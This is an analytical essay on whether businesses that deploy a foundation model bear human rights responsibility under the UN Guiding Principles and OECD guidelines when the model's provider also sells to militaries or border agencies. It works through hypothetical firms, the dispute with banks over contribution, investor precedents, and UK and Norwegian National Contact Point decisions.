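Supporters of military AI argue that a democracy must be able to defend itself to protect its people's rights. If authoritarian states adopt AI weapons and democracies do not, people in the democracies could lose their freedom as well as their lives. Better software might also help soldiers avoid hitting civilians. Van Ho, a severe critic of the arms industry, agrees that states should invest in their own and their allies' defence. Technology companies have also protected people in wartime. The Global Network Initiative reports that the internet security company Cloudflare defended many Ukrainian government websites at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion.

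These are good reasons not to treat every defence contract as an abuse, but they do not show how an army will use a system. As Shift points out, the laws of war apply to those who fight in self-defence as well as to aggressors. An army with a just cause still breaks those laws if it bombs homes without checking who is inside. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025), a training guide for the UN Development Programme, also states that good works do not relieve a company of its responsibility for abuses it is involved in.

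Van Ho raises further problems with selling only to law-abiding states and victims of aggression. Someone has to judge whether a state obeys the law, and states are poor judges of themselves and their allies. Another party to the war may get hold of the weapons, and police may use them on civilians once the war is over.

Some companies say that if they refuse a sale, someone else will make it. Van Ho replies that other people's wrongdoing does not excuse one's own. That is a fair answer about responsibility, but the companies may be right that another company would step in. OpenAI and others moved onto the Pentagon's classified networks as Anthropic lost its place there. Even if refusing a harmful contract leaves the people at risk no safer, it keeps the company out of the harm, which is its responsibility under the UNGPs.

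UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, called the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. UNIDIR reasons that companies' choices about design, testing and later support can affect the risk of harm, whatever the buyer intends. Microsoft is among the contributors, who make no binding commitment.

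### Heightened due diligence and dual-use technology

Businesses connected with a war should carry out stricter checks, which the UN calls heightened due diligence. Miller and colleagues define it as a process for assessing and addressing a company's effects "on human rights and on conflict". Ordinary due diligence can miss effects on conflict. For example, a company's hiring may respect everyone's rights but still seem to favour one ethnic group, which can add to the grievances behind the violence.

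The UNGPs do not mention heightened due diligence by name. The UN Working Group derived it in 2020 from the principle that checks should become more thorough as the risk rises. Armed conflict is the most obvious trigger, but the working group also lists political upheaval, weak courts, security forces outside civilian control and a history of atrocities. Warning signs such as emergency laws or a ban on news media count too. A company in such a place should take three steps:

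1. Identify the causes of the tensions and what could set off violence.
2. Map the main actors, their motives and their capacity for violence.
3. Work out how its own operations, products or services affect the tensions between them.

A mining company can do this for the district around its mine, but it is harder for a software company whose client is a government at war on another continent. The Global Network Initiative notes that companies may not see how governments use their services, and that a peacetime contract can quickly become a wartime one. It therefore recommends that companies examine the government's human rights record and ask whether they could meaningfully prevent misuse. Civil society experts at its meeting also wanted companies to keep the right to end a contract if the government breaks its terms or international law.

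Van Ho suggests that a company should apply the stricter checks if, in the past 15 years, the state has faced credible accusations of war crimes or has invaded another state in breach of the UN Charter. The period is that long because peace agreements last 14 years on average. Few large armies that have fought recently would avoid these checks, so an AI provider could seldom treat a major military power as a low-risk buyer.

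Shift sees a red flag where a company's commercial success depends substantially on products with harmful uses, especially if the buyers are inclined towards those uses. It gives dual-use technology as an example. A foundation model is dual-use, but Firm A's help window for shoppers is not an obvious military product, so the warning applies more to Firm A's provider than to Firm A. It would apply to Firm C if the firm depended on sales to the border agency and the agency had a record of abuse.

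## When would a deployer cause or contribute to the harm?

If an army uses a provider's model to choose targets and unlawfully kills civilians, the deaths are an adverse impact. A firm that buys from the same provider has to work out whether it caused the deaths, contributed to them, or has a weaker connection or none. This matters because only firms that caused or contributed to a harm have to help repair it.

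### What the two tests require

A firm causes a harm if its own activities, including its failures to act, are enough to bring it about. The OECD's general due diligence guidance (2018) gives the example of an employer that discriminates against women in hiring. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives a generative AI example, in which a private security company builds a surveillance tool and uses it to watch political dissidents.

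Firms A, B and C could not cause the deaths in this sense, because the army has to decide to attack. They could still cause other harms with the same model. If Firm B used it to sort job applications and turned women down as a result, Firm B would have caused the discrimination.

Contribution is harder to define. According to the OECD, a firm contributes if its activities combine with other people's to produce the harm, or if it causes, facilitates or incentivises someone else to do it. The contribution must be substantial, so minor or trivial ones do not count. Three factors help to decide whether a firm has crossed that line:

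- how far the firm encouraged the harm, or raised the risk of it
- whether the firm knew about the harm or should have foreseen it
- how far the firm's own actions reduced the risk.

A retailer might set a very short deadline that it knows from past orders its supplier cannot meet, and also restrict subcontracting. If the supplier's staff then work excessive overtime, and the retailer did nothing to prevent it, the retailer may have contributed to the harm. A business relationship alone is not necessarily a contribution, and neither is an activity that merely creates the general conditions in which harm can happen.

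Unlike the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, the UNGPs do not require a contribution to reach a particular level before it counts. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, noted this difference in 2017 advice but concluded that it matters little in practice. To contribute at all, a firm must influence the other party enough to make the abuse happen or become more likely, which already rules out trivial effects. The OECD (2023) kept its threshold when it updated the commentary on its guidelines. Its guidance on responsible AI builds on the same framework and, according to the law firm Freshfields, uses the same three categories of involvement.

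### The dispute about banks

Much of the detail in the contribution test comes from an argument about banks. In January 2017 the Thun Group, whose members included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a discussion paper on what the UNGPs mean for banks. The group argued that a bank would generally not contribute to harm from its clients' operations, because that harm was "not occurring as part of the bank's own activities". It also claimed that a loan for a particular project connects a bank more closely to any harm than a general loan to a company does.

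If the banks had been right, deployers would have little reason to worry about causing or contributing to the harm. Firm A could argue that what its provider does with its fee is the provider's own activity, and that the fee is even less tied to any particular project than a general loan is.

Ruggie (2017), the Harvard professor who drafted the UNGPs for the UN, strongly disagreed. In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, he objected that the banks had defined contribution so narrowly that they could almost never be guilty of it. In his view, contribution and linkage lie on a continuum. A firm's place on it depends on how far the firm enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known about the harm, and the quality of its efforts to reduce it. His example was a general loan to a private prison company facing allegations of severe abuse. A bank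 that made the loan without a thorough investigation and strict conditions would be "squarely in 'contribution' territory", even though the loan was not for any particular prison.

Earlier UN advice had also contradicted the banks. BankTrack's *"Contribution" and "Direct Linkage" to Human Rights Impacts Through Bank Finance*, a fact sheet by a campaign group that monitors banks, quotes a 2012 UN guide under which a company may contribute to harm by lending vehicles to security forces that use them to reach villages and commit atrocities. In a 2013 letter, the UN human rights office applied the same reasoning to mining, saying that a bank could contribute to harm by financing a mine that displaces communities without safeguards. If the project had safeguards and the harm happened anyway, in breach of agreed standards, the bank might only be directly linked to it.

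BankTrack also asked OHCHR for formal advice, which it received in June 2017. OHCHR agreed that there is a continuum and explained what moves a bank along it:

- Incentivising harm takes a specific action or decision that makes the client more likely to do it, such as recommending cost cuts that will probably destroy the livelihoods of people near a building project. Having the client as a client would not normally be enough.
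- Facilitating harm means adding to the conditions that make it possible. An ordinary loan does not do this by itself, but a bank may facilitate harm if it knows or should know of a risk and does nothing to make the client reduce it.
- Good due diligence keeps a bank away from contribution, because it helps the bank find risks and act on them. A policy that staff ignore does not.

If a bank learns of a continuing abuse to which its loan is directly linked and fails to take reasonable steps, it may eventually become a contributor. But OHCHR does not treat a bank that took reasonable steps as a contributor simply because the harm happened. Otherwise a bank would count as contributing to every harm connected with its loans, however careful it had been.

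OHCHR wrote this advice for banks and their clients, but added that many of the same considerations apply to a bank's suppliers. That makes it useful for Firm A, whose provider is its supplier. But its cases all involve clients that cause harm while using the bank's money or services, not harm caused by a supplier's other clients.

A second business-side paper, the law firm Debevoise's discussion draft *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (February 2017), tried to define these terms more precisely for companies. In a letter to the OECD, Ruggie (2017) objected to its argument that a firm is directly linked to a harm only if it benefits from that harm. He also criticised an OECD draft for using the word "significant" to decide whether a firm has contributed. Severity affects which harms a firm should deal with first, he wrote, but not whether it is involved.

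Both objections matter for deployers. Firm A would not become a contributor just because military work had improved the model it rents, and the number of people an army kills does not turn a trivial contribution into a substantial one. However, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) warns that people may see a company as complicit if it appears to benefit from abuses or stays silent about abuse related to its own business, even where no court would agree.

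### Do a deployer's fees fund military work?

The simplest case against Firm A is that its payments help fund everything its provider does. A provider does not need to keep separate accounts for shopping chatbots and army prototypes, and revenue from ordinary businesses helps pay to train the models that armies later buy.

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing. Firm A pays $20,000 a year, so its $10,000 for those six months would be about one dollar in every 1.6 million. If Firm B paid $10 million a year, its share would still be only about 0.03%.

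Firm A's fee looks larger beside the $200 million ceiling on each provider's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, of which it is one ten-thousandth, but this comparison can mislead. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay over the whole contract, and the actual payments may be lower and spread over more than one year. The Pentagon pays this money to the provider and so covers at least part of the cost of the military work, which means that one ten-thousandth is not Firm A's share of that cost. The ceiling also does not show what the work costs, so we cannot use it to determine whether commercial buyers subsidise the work.

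The test is whether the firm's activity substantially raised the risk of harm, so a small percentage does not settle the question. Firm A's fee seems unlikely to have that effect, because the provider would have signed the same contract without it and the army would have had the same model. At most, the fees of all commercial buyers help to create the general conditions for military use, which the OECD says is not necessarily contribution. Whether Firm A could change anything by withholding its fee is a separate question.

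Ruggie's prison example is the best reply to this, since it shows that money can contribute to a harm without being set aside for a harmful project. But the abuse in his example happens in the company's main business, so almost any loan supports it, whereas Anthropic took in billions of dollars from metered use and subscriptions in six months. A bank can also refuse a loan or attach conditions to it, while a firm with 12 staff probably has to accept the provider's standard terms. The cases would be much closer if a buyer advanced hundreds of millions of dollars to a company that mostly made targeting software.

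Another possible reply is that small payments add up. Ten thousand firms like Firm A would pay $200 million a year, and the OECD's definition covers activities that cause harm in combination, as when several factories each release a little waste and together poison a river. But the waste does the damage directly, whereas the fees harm nobody until a provider decides to sell to an army and the army decides to attack unlawfully. The OECD excludes trivial contributions without explaining how to treat thousands of them together, so its guidance does not directly address this argument. I think the better reading is that each firm's own effect counts, because both the OECD and OHCHR ask what the individual firm did to make the harm more likely.

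A deployer might contribute to the harm if it did more than pay for a service, for example by urging the provider to take on military work or agreeing to help finance a military version of the model in return for a discount. A shareholder can also do more than a buyer. In one OECD example, an investor on a steel plant's board may be a contributor because it votes against equipment that would have stopped the plant from polluting a community's drinking water.

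### Data, feedback and joint development

Deployers also give their providers things other than money. These may be worth little but can be more directly connected to a harmful use.

The most obvious way a deployer could contribute to the harm is by supplying user data. This argument applies only if the contract lets the provider train its models on the messages that shoppers send to Firm A's assistant. If it does, the data could do harm in two ways.

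A deployer might contribute to harm if an agency gets its users' messages and uses them against those users. The United Nations gives a similar example of a company accused of contributing to harm, in which the company gives a government data about internet users and the government uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents. Firm A would be in a similar position if it passed on identifiable messages when it knew, or should have known, that the provider shared such data with a security agency. Sending data to a provider that uses it only for training is a very different case.

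The messages could also improve the model, and an army could then use the improved version. A few thousand questions about late parcels would make very little difference to a model that picks out targets. In BSR's example, a data supplier contributes to harm by knowingly selling a developer datasets with large amounts of discriminatory content, and that content later leads to discrimination.

A deployer could contribute to the harm by giving the provider rare data. Suppose a translation firm has thousands of hours of recorded speech in a minority's language, and the provider needs the recordings before its model can understand that language. If the firm hands them over knowing that a security service persecutes the minority and buys from the same provider, it might be contributing to the harm. BSR relies here on OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use*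 (2020), a paper from the UN human rights office's technology project. The paper counts a company as facilitating harm if it supplies a component or input that becomes a critical factor in the harmful use, or customises a product in a way that makes misuse more likely.

Feedback and bug reports usually matter less. If Firm A reports that the model confuses dates, the fix may reach every version, including a military one. A more reliable model might make a mistaken attack less likely, or it might be more useful to soldiers who mean to attack civilians. Firm A cannot know which, and it did not intend either. Asking the provider to stop the model from refusing certain requests needs more thought. If Firm C complained that the model would not rank travellers by religion, and the provider removed the refusal for all its government buyers, Firm C would have helped make discrimination possible well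 beyond its own product.

Firm B could most easily become involved in military harm through joint development. Suppose Firm B and the provider build a tool that recognises damaged goods in warehouse video, and the provider later adapts it to recognise vehicles in drone footage. Firm B's expertise has now gone into a military product, and its responsibility depends mainly on whether it could have foreseen this and how much its work mattered. If the provider already had a contract to analyse drone footage, and Firm B placed no limits on the tool's reuse, Firm B would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the result. A jointly built assistant that explains the shop's returns policy would raise no such problem.

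Resale can change any deployer's position. Firm A sells its assistant to other businesses, and one of them might resell it to a police force. BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* notes that technology vendors often cannot see or control who ends up with their products, so the companies that resell them need to address harmful uses too. A firm that sells a model directly to a security agency has at least helped the agency obtain it, and should ask the same questions about that sale as Firm C.

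### Firms A and B

On the evidence so far, Firm A neither causes nor contributes to harm from the provider's military work. It pays a tiny fee, supplies only ordinary data and bug reports, and has no say in the military contract. The same is true of Firm B as long as it only buys the service, but it should examine any joint project separately.

The hardest question for both firms is whether doing nothing could make them contributors. The military contracts are public news, so neither firm can easily say that it could not have known. In BSR's flowchart, a firm is a contributor if its products or business relationships are involved in a harm and its due diligence is poor. Read literally, this might make Firm A a contributor to an airstrike because it failed to investigate its provider. But BSR describes the chart as illustrative, and OHCHR's reasoning is narrower. For OHCHR, a failure to act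 matters when it helps someone else do harm, and a firm may become a contributor over time if it ignores a harm to which it is already directly linked. Whether Firm A has such a link depends on how the army's conduct is connected to Firm A's own product.

### Firm C and the border agency

Firm C is in the same position as Firm A regarding the provider's work for the army, unless the provider reuses something that Firm C helped to build. Its own sale to the border agency is different because Firm C chose the buyer, designed the product, and may train the agency's staff and maintain the software. Lending vehicles to security forces is a close parallel, because a vehicle, like a foundation model, has many harmless uses.

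The sale does not make Firm C a contributor automatically. The table applies the OECD's three factors to two versions of it.

| Factor | Contribution unlikely | Contribution plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the risk | Firm C sells a standard tool that translates forms at a crossing | Firm C adapts the tool to combine phone locations with visa records and find asylum seekers |
| Foreseeing the harm | A careful search finds no credible reports of abuse by the agency | UN investigators have reported that the agency returns people to persecution |
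| Reducing the risk | The contract bans harmful uses, and Firm C can check and suspend the service | Firm C sets no limits and keeps sending updates after complaints |

Most real sales would fall between the two columns. Ruggie advises judging the factors together, so a contract that bans abuse would not excuse Firm C if it had built a tool whose main use was to find people the agency planned to send back to danger. If an agency misused the translation tool in a way Firm C had tried to prevent, Firm C would probably be directly linked to the harm rather than a contributor. It could still become a contributor if it learned of the misuse and took no reasonable steps.

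The OECD expects firms to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It also notes that a seller may lose much of its ability to monitor a product or influence the buyer once the product is sold. Firm C should therefore ask most of its questions before it signs.

Firm C might even cause a harm if its staff themselves searched travellers' private messages for the agency without a lawful basis. They would then be invading the travellers' privacy directly, as in BSR's example of the security company.

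If Firm C has contributed to a harm, it has to help repair the damage, but OHCHR does not offer a formula for dividing the cost between contributors. The agency would have the main responsibility as the body most directly involved, and Firm C should provide a remedy that matches its share. If they cannot agree on the shares, they may need a mediator or a court. If Firm C denies that it contributed at all, it would not have to provide a remedy unless a court or another binding process ordered it to, but it should still cooperate in good faith with any legitimate process that hears the complaint.

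## Is the harm directly linked to the deployer's own products?

Firms A and B probably neither cause nor contribute to the harm that an army does with their provider's model. They may still be involved through direct linkage, the weakest of the three connections in the UNGPs. Under Principle 13(b), a company that did not contribute to a harm should still try to prevent or reduce it if a business relationship makes the harm "directly linked" to the company's operations, products or services.

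A firm has to check both whether it has a business relationship with someone involved in the harm and whether that relationship connects the harm to something the firm itself does, makes or sells.

### A business relationship is not enough

The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies follow the UNGPs on this point and define a business relationship in more detail. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that monitors the guidelines, reproduces the current definition, from 2023, in *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 17*. The definition covers companies in the supply chain that "supply products or services that contribute to the enterprise's own operations". Firm A's assistant cannot run without the model, so the provider qualifies. The definition also extends beyond direct contracts, so Firm B has a business relationship with the provider even if it buys the model through a cloud reseller.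 Firm C's border agency also qualifies, because the definition includes those who "receive, license, buy or use products or services from the enterprise".

The army is harder to classify because it neither sells to Firms A and B nor buys from them. The definition ends with a general clause covering any other state or private body directly linked to a company's operations, products or services, so whether it includes the army depends on what counts as a direct link.

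Ruggie, who drafted the UNGPs, told the OECD in a 2017 letter that he put "directly" before "linked" to rule out, for example, the claim that a company is connected to all of a government's abuses because its chief executive is friendly with a minister. The abuse must be linked to the company's operations, products or services, and a relationship alone is not enough. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, also told banks in 2017 that having a client does not automatically link a bank to the client's abuses, because the link must be between the bank's product or service and the harm itself.

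However, Firm A's distance from the harm does not rule out a direct link. Roel Nieuwenkamp, who chaired the 2011 negotiations on the OECD guidelines, explained what the negotiators had meant in a note published by the OECD (2014). On that reading, a computer maker is directly linked to abuses at a mine that supplied metal for its machines, however many companies stand between them. The link does not depend on whether the computer maker made the abuses more likely, which is a question of causing or contributing to them. Nor does it depend on whether the computer maker can stop them, although this affects how it can respond.

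Firm A also cannot say that its link is merely indirect. Banks had described their connection to their clients' abuses that way, but OHCHR rejected the idea in a November 2013 letter, quoted in BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks’ human rights responsibilities*. In OHCHR's view, either a direct link exists or there is no link. Nieuwenkamp agreed, and added that the word "directly" was meant to exclude "extremely loosely connected associations".

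### The narrow reading: harm in a separate sale

On a narrow reading of the principle, a buyer is directly linked only to harm in the part of its supplier's business that serves that buyer. Nieuwenkamp gives the example of a shoe brand whose supplier also makes t-shirts for another company in a different factory. The brand is directly linked to abuses anywhere in the production of its shoes, but not to abuses in the t-shirt factory. He wrote that the negotiators accepted this view.

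*Due diligence in the financial sector*, by OECD staff members Gillard, Bijelic and van Lindert (2014), gives two similar examples. A t-shirt brand has no link to bad conditions in a separate factory where its supplier makes handbags for someone else. A bank that helps finance a highway has no link to pollution from a dam that the same developer is building in the same country.

If Firm A is like the t-shirt brand, the provider is its supplier and the army is the company that buys handbags from that supplier. The army's attack arises from the provider's separate sale to the army, so on this comparison Firm A has no link to the attack.

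Gillard and colleagues advise the t-shirt brand to consider whether the handbag factory's problems could spread to its own order, to check its own production line more closely, and to be ready to show that the two lines are separate. Under another provision of the OECD guidelines, companies should encourage responsible conduct among their suppliers where practicable, even when the companies are not linked to a harm. But the brand does not have to use its leverage, or try to increase it, to improve the handbag factory.

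These examples carry some weight because Nieuwenkamp was reporting what the negotiators had agreed. The staff note has less authority because it expresses its authors' opinions, not the OECD's official position.

### The broad reading: one model for every buyer

The narrow reading is easy to apply to factories but harder to apply to software, because a provider may train one model and rent it to both a shop and an army. Both buyers' payments help fund the next version, and their data may help train it. On a broad reading, the harm is linked to Firm A's product because the army caused it using the same model that runs Firm A's assistant.

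The wording of Principle 13(b) does not rule out a direct link. The assistant is Firm A's product, the provider is its business relationship, and the provider's model is the tool that the army used. A direct link does not require causation, so Firm A cannot object that its assistant had no effect on the attack. In Nieuwenkamp's example, the t-shirts go to a different buyer than the other product and come from a different factory. Neither he nor the OECD staff say whether the harm would be directly linked if one factory made both.

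The best way to answer this is to look at where the harm happens. If a clothing factory mistreats its workers, that mistreatment is part of how its shirts are made, even if the same workers also sew handbags for another company. An airstrike happens when the army uses the model, and is not part of how the provider made Firm A's assistant. Similarly, if a steelworks sells the same sheet steel to a carmaker and a bomb maker, it would be odd to say that the bombing of a village is directly linked to the cars, even though the carmaker's orders help keep the steelworks open.

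A supporter of the broad reading could accept this and argue instead that the deployer is linked to the harm through the money it pays the provider. This argument has a serious precedent, because UN and OECD advice treats investors as linked to harm from any part of the companies they own.

### What the advice to investors adds

In April 2013 OHCHR answered a question from SOMO, a Dutch research group, about investors that own a small part of a company. Social Watch's *The Call to Stop Corporate Human Rights Abuses* (2013) quotes OHCHR's conclusion that harms from the company's activities can "reasonably be considered as being directly linked" to the investor's operations, products or services.

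The Norwegian National Contact Point (2013) cited this letter a month later. National Contact Points are government offices that hear complaints about companies breaching the OECD guidelines. Campaign groups had complained about Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's oil fund and owned 0.9% of POSCO, a South Korean steel company. They said a steel plant POSCO planned in India would displace more than 20,000 people. NBIM argued that the guidelines did not apply to minority shareholders, and declined to answer 32 written questions. The Norwegian office replied that a company's harms are directly linked to its investors, including small ones. According to its summary, it concluded that NBIM had violated the guidelines and lacked a strategy for finding and handling possible human rights violations in the companies it invests in. It did not investigate what POSCO had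 done in India.

In *Scope and application of 'business relationships' in the financial sector* (2014), Gillard and colleagues concluded that a minority shareholding can in principle be a business relationship, which supports part of this decision. The OECD's working party on responsible business approved the note in March 2014.

In their separate note on direct linkage, they go further and suggest that a bank that lends for a client's general purposes would probably have to respond to harm from any of the client's activities, while a bank that finances one project may only have to respond to harm from that project. They also consider an investor directly linked to harm by companies that it owns only through an index fund, which buys a fixed list of shares. They present the distinction between loans as an initial idea for further work. It is hard to reconcile with the claim of the Thun Group,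 the banks that disputed the UNGPs in 2017, that a general loan is further from the harm than a project loan.

OHCHR took a similarly broad view in 2021, when OECD Watch and BankTrack asked about banks that hold shares for clients. The Swiss NCP had decided that the bank UBS did not have a business relationship with Hikvision just because it held Hikvision shares for clients. Campaigners accuse Hikvision, a Chinese company, of aiding the mass surveillance of Uighurs. OHCHR did not comment on UBS, but advised that a bank has a direct link to a company whose shares it holds for clients, because holding and trading those shares is the service it sells. It saw no reason to exclude whole categories of financial service, since banks could then avoid scrutiny by choosing an excluded type of transaction.

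Paying for a model resembles investing in some ways. The provider can spend Firm A's fee on any project, as it could a general loan. Firm A may see as little of the provider's military work as NBIM saw of a construction site in India. A small payment is no defence, given that NBIM owned less than 1% of POSCO.

The differences between Firm A and an investor matter more than the similarities. An investor owns a share of the whole company, so its investment depends on every contract the company signs, including the military ones. Firm A owns no part of the provider and pays for answers to shoppers' questions, so its position is closer to that of the bank that financed only the highway. The highway loan may also free the developer's own money for the dam, but Gillard and colleagues found no link between the loan and the dam.

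A bank also differs from Firm A because its product is money, which the client may use to do harm. Firm A supplies an assistant to shops and their buyers, and the fee it pays its provider is the price of a supply. If paying a supplier were enough to create a direct link, the t-shirt brand would be linked to the handbag factory, since its payments support the company that runs both factories.

The advice to investors does apply to a provider's owners. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, so on OHCHR's reasoning they would be directly linked to any harm from Anthropic's military work, whether or not they use Claude. If Firm B bought shares in its provider, the shares would link it to such harm in the same way, but its shopping assistant still would not. A large advance payment that the provider could spend as it liked would also be closer to a general loan than an ordinary bill is.

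### A cable to a drone base

NCP decisions also help show how far a link extends. In one of the most similar cases, Reprieve, a British human rights group, complained that BT, the telecoms company, supplied a cable between American military facilities in Britain and Djibouti. American drones flew from the Djibouti base, and Reprieve represented people affected by strikes in Yemen. BT sold directly to the military, which puts it nearer to the harm than Firm A.

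In *Complaint from Reprieve against BT* (2015), the UK National Contact Point rejected the complaint, as it had rejected an earlier version in 2014. The office accepted that BT's cable was probably part of a "military internet", and that BT would have expected it to carry military traffic. But the cable was a general-purpose product. Nothing showed that drone operations needed it or that BT had designed it for them, and one of the strikes took place before BT signed its contract. The office added that Reprieve's argument would apply equally to any other link in the network.

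If BT had no case to answer, Firm A seems to have even less of one. But the decision is a weak precedent. It was an initial assessment of whether the complaint deserved further examination, and the office could not require BT to hand over information. Whether drone operations needed the cable is also a question about causation, which Nieuwenkamp says is irrelevant to a direct link. Finally, the office looked for British government policy or findings by international authorities that should have made BT more careful. The UNGPs treat a company's responsibility as separate from its government's, so the absence of a British policy against the strikes should not have mattered much.

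### Four cases

The narrow reading has better support overall. It matches Ruggie's explanation, the negotiators' example and OHCHR's advice to banks, while the strongest support for the broad reading concerns owners and lenders. Under the narrow reading, the answer still varies by case because deployers can also send data to the provider.

| Situation | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Better answer |
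|---|---|---|---|
| One model serves the deployer and the army | No link | Link | No link, unless abuse went into making the model |
| The provider builds a separate model for government | No link | Link, through shared revenue or technology | No link |
| The deployer's data trains the shared model | Link if the harmful use draws on that data | Link | Depends on the data |
| An agency obtains the deployer's users' data through the provider | Link | Link | Link |

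The army buys the model in a separate sale, so its use of the model does not link the harm to Firm A's assistant, even though both rely on the same model. There would be a link if the harm happened while the provider was making the model. Suppose an intelligence service unlawfully intercepted private calls and gave the recordings to the provider, which trained the shared model on them. The breach of privacy would be part of how the provider made Firm A's product, as abuses at a mine are part of how a computer maker gets its metal. Because the Pentagon's 2025 contracts allow providers to receive test data, Firm A has good reason to ask where its model's training data comes from.

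**A separate model for government**, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, is the closest parallel to the second factory. A provider might make one by giving its commercial model extra training, so the two could still share most of their technology. That would matter on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading the army's use is still a separate sale. Firm A should treat any abuse as a warning about the provider and check that the abuse does not affect Firm A's own service.

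**The deployer's data trains the model.** Here Firm A also supplies data to its provider. The comparison with a bank works better in this case, because the question is whether someone does harm with what the firm provided. For example, the translation firm's recordings train a model to understand a minority's language. If a security service used the model to understand calls it had intercepted unlawfully, its abuse would be directly linked to the firm's data, even if the firm could not have known.

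Shoppers' questions about late parcels are a harder case. They become a tiny part of a very large set of training data, and nobody could say which of the army's results drew on them. This looks like the kind of loose association the negotiators wanted to exclude. A tiny amount of metal may be enough to link a computer maker to a mine, but that metal is physically in the computer and came from the place where people suffered. The shoppers' messages went the other way, into a general-purpose product. Despite its weaknesses, the BT decision offers some support for treating such an input as too remote. The best available answer is that there is probably no link, and Firm A could avoid the problem if it can stop the provider from training on its data.

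**An agency obtains the users' data.** Suppose a shopper types a complaint into Firm A's help window, with a name and address. The assistant sends the message to the provider, which stores it. A security agency then gets the message from the provider and uses it to find the shopper. The agency has harmed a user of Firm A's product with information the product collected, so the link is clear on either reading. This is true even if the agency does not use the provider's model or have a contract with the provider.

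Ruggie's letter supports this answer. He objected to a law firm's proposal to limit the term "business relationships" to those with mutual commercial benefit, because that would leave out state agencies that seek private information from internet and social media companies. He wrote that such agencies had involved companies in possible human rights harms that the companies then had to deal with.

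A product can't be linked to a harm unless there is one, and a narrow, lawful request about one suspect probably does not violate anyone's rights. But if Firm A sends the provider more personal information than it needs to, despite a known risk, it may move closer to contributing to a harm.

Proving what happened can be much harder than deciding whether the alleged conduct would create a direct link. The UK National Contact Point's *Complaint from an NGO against 6 UK based telecommunication companies* (2014) concerned claims that the companies had helped British agencies tap undersea cables on a mass scale, beyond what the law required. The office rejected the complaint because the campaign group could not substantiate it. Several companies said the law prevented them from discussing interception requests, and one said responding to the specific claims would be a crime.

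The UK National Contact Point reached a similar result in a companion to its decision on BT's cable, also published as *Complaint from Reprieve against BT* (2015). Reprieve alleged that British and American agencies intercepted the communications of BT's clients and used the intelligence in military operations in Yemen. Its evidence against BT came from press articles about leaked documents that neither side could produce. The office considered the leak's source credible in general, but held that the articles did not establish BT's involvement. A deployer could also lack evidence if the law prevented its provider from revealing a request, so its product might be directly linked to a harm it never hears about.

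### What Firms A and B would have to do

On the narrow reading, Firm A would concentrate on its own assistant, finding out what happens to its users' messages, whether the provider trains on them, and whether the provider's military work could affect the service it buys. It could encourage the provider to behave responsibly, but it would not have to try to stop an army's attacks. Firm B would do the same for its shop, with more formal records to match its size, and would separately check any shares it held in the provider or tools they had built together. The OECD guidelines would not prevent either firm from doing more.

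On the broad reading, both firms would have to respond to the army's conduct. They would need to monitor credible reports of abuse, press the provider to act, try to gain influence if they had too little, and consider leaving the provider if that failed. Firm A's 12 staff and $20,000 a year would limit what it could achieve, but would not remove its responsibility.

The same reasoning would also apply to services other than AI models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have agreements to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a firm that bought only email or cloud storage from one of them might be linked to harm the Pentagon caused using the same service. Because the most severe harms come first under the UNGPs, Firm A might have to address an airstrike it could not influence before a leak of callers' details it could fix quickly.

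Defenders of the broad reading could answer that investors already face this problem. The Norwegian NCP recommended that NBIM identify the main risks in each sector, work with other investors and publish its strategy. It did not ask the fund to investigate every company in its portfolio. Firm B, with 30,000 staff, could do something similar for its technology suppliers. Firm A would probably have to rely on other organisations' research and add its name to a joint letter.

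## What should a small deployer check, and what can it find out?

Firm A probably has no responsibility under the UNGPs for what an army does with its provider's model, but it has to check before it can be sure. Its own assistant could also harm the shoppers who use it. Official guidance covers the assistant in detail but offers much less on the army's use of the model.

### What the guidance covers

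The UN Human Rights Council working group's report of May 2025 concerns states and businesses that buy AI without developing it. It recommends that a firm start by learning which AI systems it and its business partners use. The firm should then work out whose rights each system affects and consult those people, paying special attention to groups at higher risk, such as children and people with disabilities. The report does not discuss a provider's sales to other buyers. The closest it comes is recommending that firms use their influence over suppliers throughout an AI system's life cycle. That could include a military version of a model, but the report does not mention one.

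The OECD's guidance of February 2026 sorts companies into three groups. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, chips, cloud computing or capital, Group 2 builds AI systems, and Group 3 uses them. Firm B is in Group 3. Firm A is in both Group 2 and Group 3, which the OECD allows, because it builds an assistant and also uses another company's model. As a builder, it should keep a register of its AI systems, test them, and consider ways to flag risky sales. As a user, it should identify the companies that develop the systems it depends on, and question any it identifies as high-risk in its own checks.

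The provider is also in Group 2, so the OECD's advice on flagging risky sales applies to its dealings with an army. A deployer could reasonably ask how the provider vets such buyers. The OECD does not make this connection itself, and its examples concern harms other than those caused by a supplier's other buyers. In one, a company developing software to detect skin cancer buys images from a firm whose workers suffer from labelling graphic material. In another, a company sells staff-monitoring software to an employer that uses it against union organisers.

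*New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the campaign group OECD Watch, criticises the OECD's guidance for giving too few examples of the harms AI can do, and for failing to call out governments as users and potential "mis-users" of AI. It still recommends the guidance to campaign groups as a useful resource.

The complaint about governments is largely fair. The OECD's list of high-risk uses, drawn from the EU AI Act and a G7 code, includes policing and border control but not choosing military targets. A small firm that screened its provider against that list could therefore miss the most lethal use. The OECD does name police and intelligence agencies among the users that can make a system riskier, and it warns companies against helping to repress peaceful protest.

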